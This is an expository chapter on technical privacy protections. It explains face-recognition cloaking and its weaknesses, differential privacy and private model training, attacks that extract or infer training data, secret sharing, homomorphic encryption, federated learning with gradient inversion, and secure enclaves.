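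One way to defeat cloaking is to train a face recogniser to treat cloaked and original photographs alike. The cloaking tools are public, so an operator can create the training data by cloaking a set of celebrity photographs. In experiments by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, an ordinary recogniser made errors on 55% to 77% of the test photographs of people who used cloaks, compared with 8% for people who did not. After the extra training, cloaked users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The researchers also trained a detector that spotted cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall.

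The other way to defeat a cloak is to wait for a newer recogniser. An updated Fawkes from April 2021 failed against MagFace, a recogniser published the month before. LowKey failed against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. Neither recogniser's designers had been trying to defeat cloaks. A better cloak also doesn't protect old photographs. When half of a user's pictures had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the updated one, the recogniser that the update was designed to fool made errors only 6% of the time. An operator who can defeat older cloaks can use the older pictures and ignore the newer ones. The researchers therefore don't expect an arms race in which cloaks and recognisers keep improving in response to each other.

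Most people have a simpler problem, which is that a single uncloaked picture online greatly weakens the protection, and they posted theirs years ago.

### Newer cloaks

Researchers have kept building cloaks and often report success rates above 90%. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined 13 methods and found that many of the tests gave the recogniser the whole photograph. Real systems find the face, rotate and scale it to a standard position and crop it, which disturbs the cloak's fine pattern. With that step included, a standard cloak's success rate fell from 55% to 24%, while that of a stronger cloak they had built fell from 93% to 86%. On three modern recognisers that neither cloak had been designed against, the step removed 90% to 98% of the standard cloak's protection and 20% to 69% of the stronger one's.

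Much of this loss is avoidable. Designing the cloak to account for the cropping step added 24 to 58 percentage points on those three recognisers and a commercial system. LowKey accounted for cropping in 2021, but later designers dropped the practice. Cloaks can therefore work better against today's recognisers than realistic tests of the usual designs suggest. The objection about retraining still applies, because the photograph can't be changed after publication.

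Other recent work makes cloaks easier to use. *AuraMask* (2026) presents them as attractive, visible photo filters that take one to three seconds to apply, while older tools could take minutes. But the recognisers in its tests include FaceNet and ArcFace, which date from 2015 and 2018. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) builds a cloak from one picture and finds that how well the cloak withstands blurring, compression and similar changes depends on the recogniser. Related tools are meant to stop AI from editing portraits, but *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) shows that ordinary image processing can disable those too.

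### Who benefits, and when it is too late

These tools are most useful to someone hiding from a stalker. She can edit her posts before anyone sees them, and removing one revealing sentence may be enough to defeat a stalker who has only a few dollars and an evening to spend on the search. She has to do this for every post, because he can combine clues from different ones. Cloaking, which slightly alters a photograph to mislead face recognition, may keep her new photographs out of face search results for a while, provided that no friend has posted an uncloaked photograph of her.

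A company can't remove names and telephone numbers from the customer database it works with, so a fraud group that steals the database gets everything in it. Removing these details protects only extra copies, such as those the company gives to analysts or uses to train a model. It would still be worth doing, because each of those copies can also leak.

A state agency that can order a platform to hand over original posts and account details does not need to decipher the rewritten ones. It may also hold everyone's identity photographs, and it can retrain its recogniser at any time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that the police might even target people whose cloaks they detect. None of this affects the group renting chips, which may not need personal data at all.

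All of these methods have to be applied before anyone copies the data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) traces how a picture passes from a website into a web archive, then into a public table of links, then into the datasets that people download using those links, and finally into AI models. The paper examines CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically during the download, but the software missed at least 100 million faces, and any user can switch it off. By the time of the study, people had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets 2.2 million times.

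Hong and colleagues also describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection of the same kind, and wanted them taken down. One of its makers replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, because the collection held only links. Deleting the records from that website would not have removed any copies people had already downloaded.

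## Differential privacy for statistics and model training

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a result calculated from many people's records, such as a count, an average or a trained AI model. It treats every detail as identifying, so it avoids a weakness of redaction, which relies on someone guessing which details could identify a person and can easily miss one. Differential privacy does not help someone who wants to publish a single post or photograph.

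An exact total can reveal private information about one person, even if no names are published. Suppose the clinic on Ruth Calder's island publishes the exact number of its patients who take antidepressants, and the figure rises from 120 in the month before she registers to 121 in the month after. If nothing else has changed, a neighbour who compares the two figures can infer that she takes antidepressants.

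### The definition

Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the standard definition. Let M be a method of calculation that includes some randomness, D₁ and D₂ two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and S any set of possible results. M is ε-differentially private if, for all such datasets and results,

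Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

Either dataset can be the one that includes the person, so the limit applies in both directions. A smaller epsilon (ε) means more privacy. The factor e^ε is 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.72 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

Adding Ruth's data can therefore multiply the probability of any consequence she fears from the published figures by at most e^ε. If an insurer had a 2% chance of raising her premium because of statistics that left her out, the chance with her included would be at most 3.3% at ε = 0.5. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that people will learn nothing about her. If a survey finds that most rural vets are exhausted, her neighbours may conclude that she is too, whether or not she took part.

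Many uses rely on a looser version, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

This allows rare failures, which can remove all privacy protection for the people affected. Near and Darais note that a method that picks one of n people at random and publishes their full record can meet this definition if δ is greater than 1/n. For a dataset of a million people, a δ of 10⁻⁵ would permit a method that publishes about ten complete records. A sensible δ is therefore far smaller than 1/n.

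### A count with noise

The clinic can meet the stricter definition by adding a random number to its count. The number usually comes from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, in which larger values are exponentially less likely. The distribution's scale is the most that one person could change the result, divided by ε. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the scale is 1/0.5 = 2. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8, and 95% of the random numbers fall within 6 of zero.

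If the true count is c, the probability density of publishing x is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x − c|). Moving c from 120 to 121 changes |x − c| by at most 1, so it changes the density by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65, as the definition requires. The clinic might publish 118 one month and 123 the next. The noise in the difference between the two figures has a standard deviation of 4, which hides a true rise of one.

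The amount of noise is the same whatever the size of the group. An error of 6 hardly matters in a count of 120,000, but it makes a count of 3 useless. In a census district that Near and Darais use as an example, the likely error at ε = 1 was larger than the district's American Indian population. Statisticians can change negative counts to zero, but this makes small groups look bigger, on average, than they are.

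Sums need a further step, because one very rich person could change a town's total income by millions. The analyst has to choose a maximum value in advance, reduce any larger value to it, and scale the noise to that maximum. If the maximum is too high, the noise obscures the total, and if it is too low, the total leaves out real income.

### What epsilon lets an attacker learn

An attacker may want to know whether Ruth is in a dataset. By Bayes' rule, a differentially private result can multiply the attacker's odds that she is by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts at even odds, the probability they assign to her being in the dataset can therefore rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is lower if the attacker starts with lower odds, as the last column shows.

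| ε | Most certainty possible, starting from 50% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 96% |

These limits hold even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset and has unlimited computing power. Most attackers have neither and would learn less. But at ε = 10 the mathematical guarantee is weak, and any real protection has to come from the attacker's limited knowledge or computing power.

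### Repeated releases and repeated records

Each further release from the same data reveals a little more. If the clinic answered the same question 100 times at ε = 0.5, with fresh noise each time, an attacker could average the answers and reduce the noise to a standard deviation of 0.28, small enough to tell 120 from 121. The privacy losses add up, so the total ε would be 50. Organisations therefore often treat ε as a budget, and ten analyses at 0.1 each use up a budget of 1. Once the budget runs out, an organisation that lets analysts ask their own questions has to refuse to answer any more.

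Adding the ε values of separate releases gives a safe upper limit on the total privacy loss, but it overstates the loss when there are many releases. Variants of the definition give a tighter limit. One of them, zero-concentrated differential privacy, gives each release a number ρ, which converts to ε by the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)). Suppose 100 releases each have a ρ of 0.001. Converting each one at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives an ε of about 0.22, and these add up to about 22. Adding the ρ values first gives 0.1, which converts to an ε of about 2.2. An ε also means little without its δ. Near and Darais calculate that a ρ of 0.1 corresponds to an ε of 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰.

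Once the clinic has published a noisy result, people can do anything with it without weakening the privacy guarantee. They can even use noisy counts to generate synthetic data, which consists of records of invented people in roughly the right proportions. To preserve a link between two columns, such as age and diagnosis, the clinic needs a count for every combination, and the noise distorts these smaller counts more. Near and Darais say that for simple tables this approach still produces much better data than neural networks trained with differential privacy. Synthetic data made without differential privacy may look anonymous but can reveal facts about the real people whose records were used to make it.

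The definition refers to "one person's data", but organisations sometimes protect only one event, such as a visit or a purchase. If the clinic scales its noise to a single visit and Ruth visits 20 times, her ε is 20 times the published one. Data protected only per taxi trip may still reveal where a regular passenger lives. Near and Darais consider the choice of what to protect more important in many ways than ε itself. They recommend protecting everything a person contributes, which usually means capping the number of records per person and adding more noise.

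### How trained models leak their data

A trained model is also a result calculated from people's data. Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its patients' notes and lets outsiders use it.

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If all the training notes came from an HIV clinic, confirming that a patient's record was among them amounts to learning their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than new text. In one of the strongest versions, the attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the hospital's model resembles more.

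In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran this attack on models with up to a billion weights. It beat chance, but its area under the curve (AUC) stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would rank the training text higher less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is weak evidence about any one person, although a few records may be much more exposed than this average suggests.

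Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) explains that researchers usually give the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites earlier findings that models memorise more if they are larger, if the text is repeated in the training data and if the prompt includes more of it. It also describes earlier work that extracted gigabytes of training data from various models.

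Some of these measurements are too high, because a good model can complete a predictable sentence it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared passages from a model's training data with similar passages from outside it. When the test was to complete ten tokens of Wikipedia text, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced about 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and 1.8% of the others, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were not evidence of memorization. The study also repeated a published method that finds a short prompt to elicit a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and the method worked just as well on a remark that a basketball player made long after the model's training had ended.

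But models also memorise text that they almost never produce. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B could show signs of having memorised book passages that it had as little as a 10⁻²⁷ chance of producing. Nobody could extract such a passage by prompting the model, so Cooper and colleagues want researchers to count text as extractable only if it is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

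Differential privacy limits both leaks, but a given ε protects much more strongly against extraction. Suppose a random ten-digit number appears in one patient's notes and nowhere else. If the model isn't trained on those notes, an attacker has a one in 10¹⁰ chance of guessing the number in one try. At ε = 10, training on the notes can raise that chance to at most about one in 450,000, plus δ. At the same ε, an attacker could still become nearly certain whether the notes were in the training data. A weak guarantee can therefore protect a long secret but leave a yes-or-no fact, such as a diagnosis, exposed.

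### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Models usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change every weight so as to reduce the model's errors, and then adjusts the weights slightly. The standard private version, DP-SGD, changes this as follows:

1. Choose a random batch, so that each example has a small, known chance of inclusion.
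2. Calculate a separate gradient for every example. Ordinary training needs only the average for the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise from a normal distribution to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
5. Update the weights, and add the privacy cost of this step to a running account.

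For a batch of B examples with gradients g₁, g₂ and so on, the update uses

(1/B) × [Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise],

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length and the noise has a standard deviation of σC. Clipping does the same job as the maximum in the income example. If C is 1, a typical example with a gradient of length 0.4 keeps it, while a very unusual one of length 6 shrinks to 1. An unusual example can therefore no longer pull the model strongly towards itself, and the noise hides the smaller pull that remains.

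The account in the last step works like the ρ calculation but also allows for the random sampling, since an example has no effect on batches that leave it out. At the end, the software converts the total into a single ε and δ for the finished model. These cover everything the model produces, however many questions people ask it.

The extra work takes a lot of computation. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) identifies clipping as the slowest part, because most software does not give easy access to each example's gradient. Private training also needs much larger batches to keep the noise small relative to the average gradient. Training a model with a billion weights means adding noise to a billion numbers. With σ at 0.61, the noise in an average over 1,000 examples would be about 19 times as long as the longest possible clipped gradient, while with 518,000 examples it would be about 4% as long.

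Engineers are reducing the memory and computation that private training needs. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the length of each gradient from random samples instead of calculating it exactly, which saves a lot of memory and computation on long texts. When they further trained a model with a billion weights this way, it performed as well as with exact clipping. *DP-OPD* (2026) uses private training to teach a small model to imitate a larger one. The training took between two and four days on a single graphics card, which a hospital could afford.

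### What private training costs in accuracy

Brundage and colleagues left open how much such protection would reduce performance. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) gives one of the clearest answers for language models. It describes a model of the same name with a billion weights, which Google trained with differential privacy from the start and then published. At release, it was the largest open-weight model trained this way. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with about 518,000 text sequences in each step's batch. In total, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or about four times the size of the dataset.

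The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and give the average share of statements in each model's answers that were factually supported.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
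|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Supported statements, science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Supported statements, AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Google's team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. This comparison probably overstates how much usefulness is lost to privacy itself, because VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training data of Gemma 2. It also trains on short sequences of 1,024 tokens, to leave enough computing power for the large batches. The loss is still large, and it is largest on trivia, because DP-SGD suppresses obscure facts that appear in only a few documents much as it suppresses private details.

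In return, VaultGemma showed no memorisation in the team's test. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples, and it never produced the next 50, even when they accepted small differences. All the Gemma models without differential privacy reproduced some of their training text in this test.

VaultGemma's formal guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is weaker than it looks because it protects sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. Some documents could appear in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately, so ε could be as high as 14 for text with seven copies. Someone whose name appears on hundreds of web pages has no meaningful formal protection. Near and Darais think this problem may be unsolvable for ordinary writing, since an email by one person about another has no obvious owner.

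A hospital has an easier task because it can start with a model that someone else trained on public text. It can then use DP-SGD only for further training on its own notes, which it can group by patient. The guarantee then covers the patients but not the people in the public text, and Google's team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

If the hospital keeps the model on its own servers, DP-SGD may also protect against more than it needs to. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that the method defends against an attacker who holds the weights, whereas users of a hosted model see only its answers. It instead proposes adding noise as the model generates text, though this would not help with an open-weight model.

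### Choosing epsilon in practice

Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, but experiments have shown that values near the top of this range do not always give meaningful privacy. How much they protect depends on the situation, as it did with the ten-digit number. The final guidelines, which NIST published in March 2025, did not settle the matter, and co-author Gary Howarth said in NIST's announcement that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

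Organisations could at least learn from one another's choices. Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* collects deployments whose makers have published their ε and the unit it protects, and separately lists those whose makers mention the technique without giving these details. The OpenDP project and its partners announced a public registry for the same purpose in 2025 (*Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*). NIST has proposed hosting it, and the proposal was still under revision in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

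The US Census Bureau has had to give up differential privacy. From 1990 to 2010, it protected census statistics mainly by swapping details between records. Desfontaines recounts in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau then found it could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. It adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census because this kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack. But the figures were less accurate than in 2010, and the noise was now visible to everyone, which angered many people who relied on the statistics.

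In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned added noise from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must instead use broader categories and withhold figures only as a last resort. Their legal duty to keep people's answers confidential still applies. Desfontaines, who specialises in differential privacy, expects the new statistics to be either much less useful or unsafe. The loss of usefulness seems likely. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reported that the public might get less data for purposes such as drawing electoral districts, and Census officials have since conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*). Broader categories also fail to solve the clinic's problem,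 because the exact number of patients on any kind of medication would still have risen by one when Ruth registered.

### What remains exposed

Differential privacy limits what results calculated from people's data can reveal about them, but most of the attackers in the earlier cases do not need such results. A stalker, for example, reads the victim's own posts. A language model trained with a perfect privacy guarantee could still be used to identify Ruth from her post about the seal, or to infer her age and occupation, because the clues are in the prompt, not the training data. A guarantee for one release also does not cover other releases. If the clinic publishes noisy counts in one report and exact counts in another, the neighbours will use the exact ones.

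The technique also leaves the original records in place, because someone must hold the true data to calculate the noisy result. Near and Darais stress that a breach of that data completely voids the guarantee. Differential privacy therefore does not protect against a fraud group that steals the database or a state agency that collects the records itself.

In local differential privacy, people who do not trust the operator add the noise themselves before sending their data. The operator never holds the true answers, but the total includes every person's noise. For a count of 10,000 people at ε = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 2.8 to about 283.

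## Computing on data without seeing it

Four other techniques can keep data from an untrusted operator without the heavy noise of local differential privacy. Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several parties, none of which can read it alone. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Federated learning leaves the data where it is and sends the model to it. A secure enclave keeps data in an isolated part of a processor, which the machine's operator should not be able to read.

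Three of these techniques could also help someone who wants a hosted model to remove identifying details from a post without revealing the original text to the provider. Federated learning would not help because it is only for training.

### Adding up secret shares

Suppose three clinics have 12, 7 and 23 patients with a rare disease and want to know the total without revealing their individual counts. Each clinic splits its count into three random shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the other clinics. The clinics keep only the last two digits of any sum, so Clinic A can split its count of 12 into 45, 80 and 87, which add up to 212.

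| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (12) | 45 | 80 | 87 |
| Clinic B (7) | 31 | 58 | 18 |
| Clinic C (23) | 64 | 9 | 50 |
| Column total, last two digits | 40 | 47 | 55 |

Each clinic adds up the column it holds and announces the total. The three totals come to 142, so there are 42 patients. Clinic A has seen 31 from B and 64 from C, but each share was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99 whatever the true counts were, so A learns nothing about those counts from the shares.

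The total still reveals something about the inputs. Clinic A can subtract its own 12 from 42 and learn that the other two have 30 patients between them, and if B and C share their counts with each other, they can work out A's exactly. Multi-party computation hides the inputs but not what people can infer from the result, so the clinics might also want to add noise to the total.

Multiplication takes more work, because it combines shares that different parties hold. Suppose two servers hold shares of two secret numbers, x and y. Beforehand, they receive shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. They then announce d = x − a and e = y − b, which reveal nothing because neither server knows a or b. Each server can now calculate its share of the product from

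xy = c + d × b + e × a + d × e.

If x is 6, y is 7, a is 2 and b is 4, then c is 8, d is 4 and e is 3, and the formula gives 8 + 16 + 6 + 12 = 42. The servers must never use the same a and b again, because subtracting the same a from two secrets and announcing the results would reveal the difference between the secrets. Each multiplication of secrets therefore needs new random numbers, and it also requires the servers to exchange messages. A language model needs a great many of these multiplications.

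Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran language models this way in *FuseFSS*. The user splits the prompt between two servers, which both have the model but cannot read the prompt unless they combine their shares. With a prompt of 64 tokens, one pass through Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights, took 10.6 seconds and produced one new token. Without the protection, the same chip would need about a hundredth of a second, roughly the time it takes to read the model's 16 GB of weights from memory, so the protection slows the model about a thousandfold. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that an earlier system, PUMA, the first of this kind to handle a model with seven billion weights, needed about five minutes per token.

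The 10.6 seconds excludes the time needed to generate 160 GB of random material for each pass, which took another 6.6 seconds. The servers cannot reuse this material. The figure also excludes network delay, because the test had no real network between the servers. For BERT-base, a much smaller model, Ma and colleagues estimate that a local network would raise the time from 1.1 seconds to 3.4, and a long-distance one to 9.9. Adding parties also increases the time. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four roughly doubled the time for one very small neural network, from 72 to 158 milliseconds, excluding network delay.

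The protection depends on the two servers not colluding. A hospital might trust two separately owned companies not to collude, but a government with power over both could order them to combine their shares of the data. Ma and colleagues also assume that both servers follow the protocol, even if they try to learn private information from what they see.

### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The user encrypts the data with a key that never leaves their device, the server calculates on the encrypted numbers (ciphertexts), and the user decrypts the result. Themis, an open-source system from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), reveals the prompt's length and the calculation time to the server, but not the prompt itself or anything the model derives from it.

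A simple scheme with whole numbers shows how this is possible, though it is far too weak for real use. The user's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit m, the user picks two random numbers, r and q, and sends m + 10r + 1,001q. To decrypt, the user divides by 1,001 and reads the last digit of the remainder.

With r = 1 and q = 5, the digit 3 becomes 5,018. With r = 2 and q = 7, the digit 2 becomes 7,029. The server can work with these numbers without knowing the key:

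- **Addition.** 5,018 + 7,029 = 12,047. The remainder is 35, and its last digit is 5, which is 3 + 2.
- **Multiplication.** 5,018 × 7,029 = 35,271,522. The remainder is 286, and its last digit is 6, which is 3 × 2.

The random 10r, called noise, hides the digit but grows as the server computes. The two ciphertexts had remainders of 13 and 22. Adding the ciphertexts gave a remainder of 35, and multiplying them gave 286. If the server multiplies by the encrypted 2 once more, the remainder should be 286 × 22 = 6,292. The noise has now made it larger than the key, so dividing by 1,001 leaves 286 again, and the user reads a 6 instead of 2, the last digit of 3 × 2 × 2.

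Language-model systems mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext and gives approximate results. In CKKS, too, a ciphertext can go through only so many multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *TurboFHE*). This refreshing, known as bootstrapping, restores the ciphertext's capacity without decrypting it. A language model needs bootstrapping repeatedly, and in the *TurboFHE* tests it took 19 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI.

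### Why non-linear steps are expensive

CKKS can add and multiply, which is enough for most of the arithmetic in a neural network, but not for the non-linear steps that need exponentials, division and square roots. One such step, softmax, turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the total of the exponentials. The server has to replace such functions with polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication.

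A polynomial approximates a function well only over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 is close to the exponential of x near zero. At x = 0.5, it gives 1.646, and the true value is 1.649. At x = 5, it gives 39 instead of 148. Real systems use better polynomials, but these also need more terms to cover a wider range, which means more multiplications in a row and more bootstrapping. The server also can't check whether an encrypted number is in range. Fan and colleagues measured the ranges on sample texts and added a safety margin, which makes a wrong answer on unusual text less likely but does not rule it out.

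For softmax, the server also shrinks the range of the scores by dividing them by a power of two, so that a short polynomial is accurate enough. It then recovers the right answer by repeatedly squaring the results and rescaling them to add up to 1. Each repetition requires more multiplications.

### How long an encrypted answer takes

Processing a prompt under encryption is becoming much faster. In September 2026, Fan et al. took 366 seconds to process 128 tokens with Llama 3 8B on one H100. In November, You et al. did the same in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

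Writing an answer is slower, because the model produces one token at a time. A prompt has enough tokens to fill the thousands of places in each ciphertext, but a single token leaves many of them empty during the non-linear steps. The server does nearly as much work on a ciphertext holding a few numbers as on a full one. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that non-linear steps took more than 70% of the time per token in an earlier system. They moved some of these steps to a different encryption scheme, which handles one number at a time by looking up the result in a table. This cut the time per token for Llama 3 8B from 8.2 minutes to 5.2 on an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. An ordinary processor needed 2.3 hours.

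At 5.2 minutes a token, an answer of 100 tokens would take almost nine hours. The A100 can read the model's weights from memory in about eight milliseconds, so generating a token this way is roughly 40,000 times slower than in ordinary use.

The user may also have to stay connected to decrypt each result and choose the next token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes the first system in which a server with graphics chips chooses the next token under encryption, so the user can go offline until the answer is ready. With GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, each new token needed 1,072 rounds of bootstrapping and took 544 seconds on an H100.

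*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids nearly all of this overhead by giving the server less to do. The user's side adds a random mask to each list of numbers, and the server multiplies the masked list by the model's weights. If the weight is 3, the secret number 5 and the mask 40, the server receives 45 and returns 135. The user's side then subtracts 3 × 40 to get 15. It also does the non-linear steps, where masks would not work. The masks are structured so that the subtraction takes little compute, but this requires some preparation with the model's weights, so the method suits open-weight models.

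Each multiplication in Maverick requires a message to the server and a reply, so the private version is practical only over a very fast connection. Merbaum and colleagues tested it inside a data centre, where a trusted chip passed most of the work to an untrusted one. With a 72-billion-weight model, the trusted chip took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare the masks. That is fast enough for a commercial service, but a remote user would have to trust a chip in someone else's building, the problem that secure enclaves try to solve.

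### Training a model without collecting the data

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together while each keeps its own records. In each round, a central server sends the current model to all the hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own records and sends back an update, which lists the changes to the model's weights. The server averages the updates, usually counting updates from hospitals with more patients more heavily, applies the average to the model and starts the next round.

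The finished model runs at normal speed. The main overhead is communication, since a full update for a model with eight billion weights is about 16 GB per hospital per round. Hospitals can reduce this by training only a small set of added weights.

No patient record leaves the hospital, but an update can contain one in disguise. Suppose a simple model predicts a patient's risk as

w₁ × age + w₂ × blood pressure + b,

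and a hospital calculates its update from one patient, aged 52 with a blood pressure of 140. The gradient for each weight is the prediction error times the matching input, and the gradient for b is the error alone. If the error is 0.3, the hospital sends 15.6, 42 and 0.3. Anyone who sees these numbers can divide the first two by the third and recover 52 and 140.

When the batch contains more patients, their data mix together. The mixture still limits what the original data could have been, as *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows for one common type of layer. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another approach, which starts with invented data and adjusts them until they produce the same gradients as the real data. Such attacks first worked on single examples. According to *A Unified Control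 Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), they have since been extended to large batches, to leaks that build up over several rounds, and to text.

The newest results weaken the case for relying on federated learning alone to protect data. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128, using one update and without tampering with the model. Earlier single-round attacks recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the model's weights. The new attack applies to the simplest form of federated learning, in which each participant sends the gradient from a single batch. Updates that combine many training steps are generally harder to reverse.

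### Hiding each update in the total

Secure aggregation is a form of multi-party computation that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In its basic version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 2 and 8. A and B agree on 30, A and C on 11, and B and C on 47.

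- A sends 5 + 30 + 11 = 46.
- B sends 2 − 30 + 47 = 19.
- C sends 8 − 11 − 47 = −50.

The random numbers cancel in the sum, leaving 5 + 2 + 8 = 15. Real protocols also need a way to recover when a hospital loses its connection halfway, because its random numbers would then not cancel.

The sum of participants' updates can still reveal information about their data. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes an attack on image models in which participants train only a small set of added weights. The attack recovered meaningful information about the training images even under secure aggregation. Summing protects less when there are few participants, and not at all when the server secretly controls all but one, since it can subtract their updates from the sum. For a formal privacy guarantee, participants have to clip their updates and add noise, as in private training. This also limits what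 the finished model reveals about its training data, which secure aggregation does not do.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

On an ordinary server, an administrator with enough access can read whatever is in memory. In a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, the processor prevents this by encrypting the enclave's data before writing them to memory. The key stays inside the processor, which decrypts the data only for the protected software. Two versions, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, can protect a whole virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer that cloud companies rent out.

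A hospital that wants to use an enclave in a distant data centre needs evidence that it is real and that it runs the right program. Attestation provides this:

1. When the enclave starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint, along with details of the hardware, using a key that only a genuine chip should have.
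3. The hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects.
4. If both are correct, the hospital releases the key to its records, encrypted so that only this enclave can use it.

The hospital no longer has to trust the cloud company's staff or software, but it does have to trust the chip maker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), this means trusting that AMD built the chip without a back door, kept its signing keys safe and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. The guide also stresses that attestation shows which code the enclave loaded, not that the code is correct. An approved program with a bug that copies patient records into a public log will still pass every check.

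Large language models run on graphics chips, so the protection has to cover those chips too. Nvidia's confidential computing encrypts the data that pass between the protected virtual machine and the graphics chip, and the chip produces its own attestation. This slows computation far less than the cryptographic methods do. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with and without protection and found that it lost 1% to 3% of its speed when well configured and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in a low figure.

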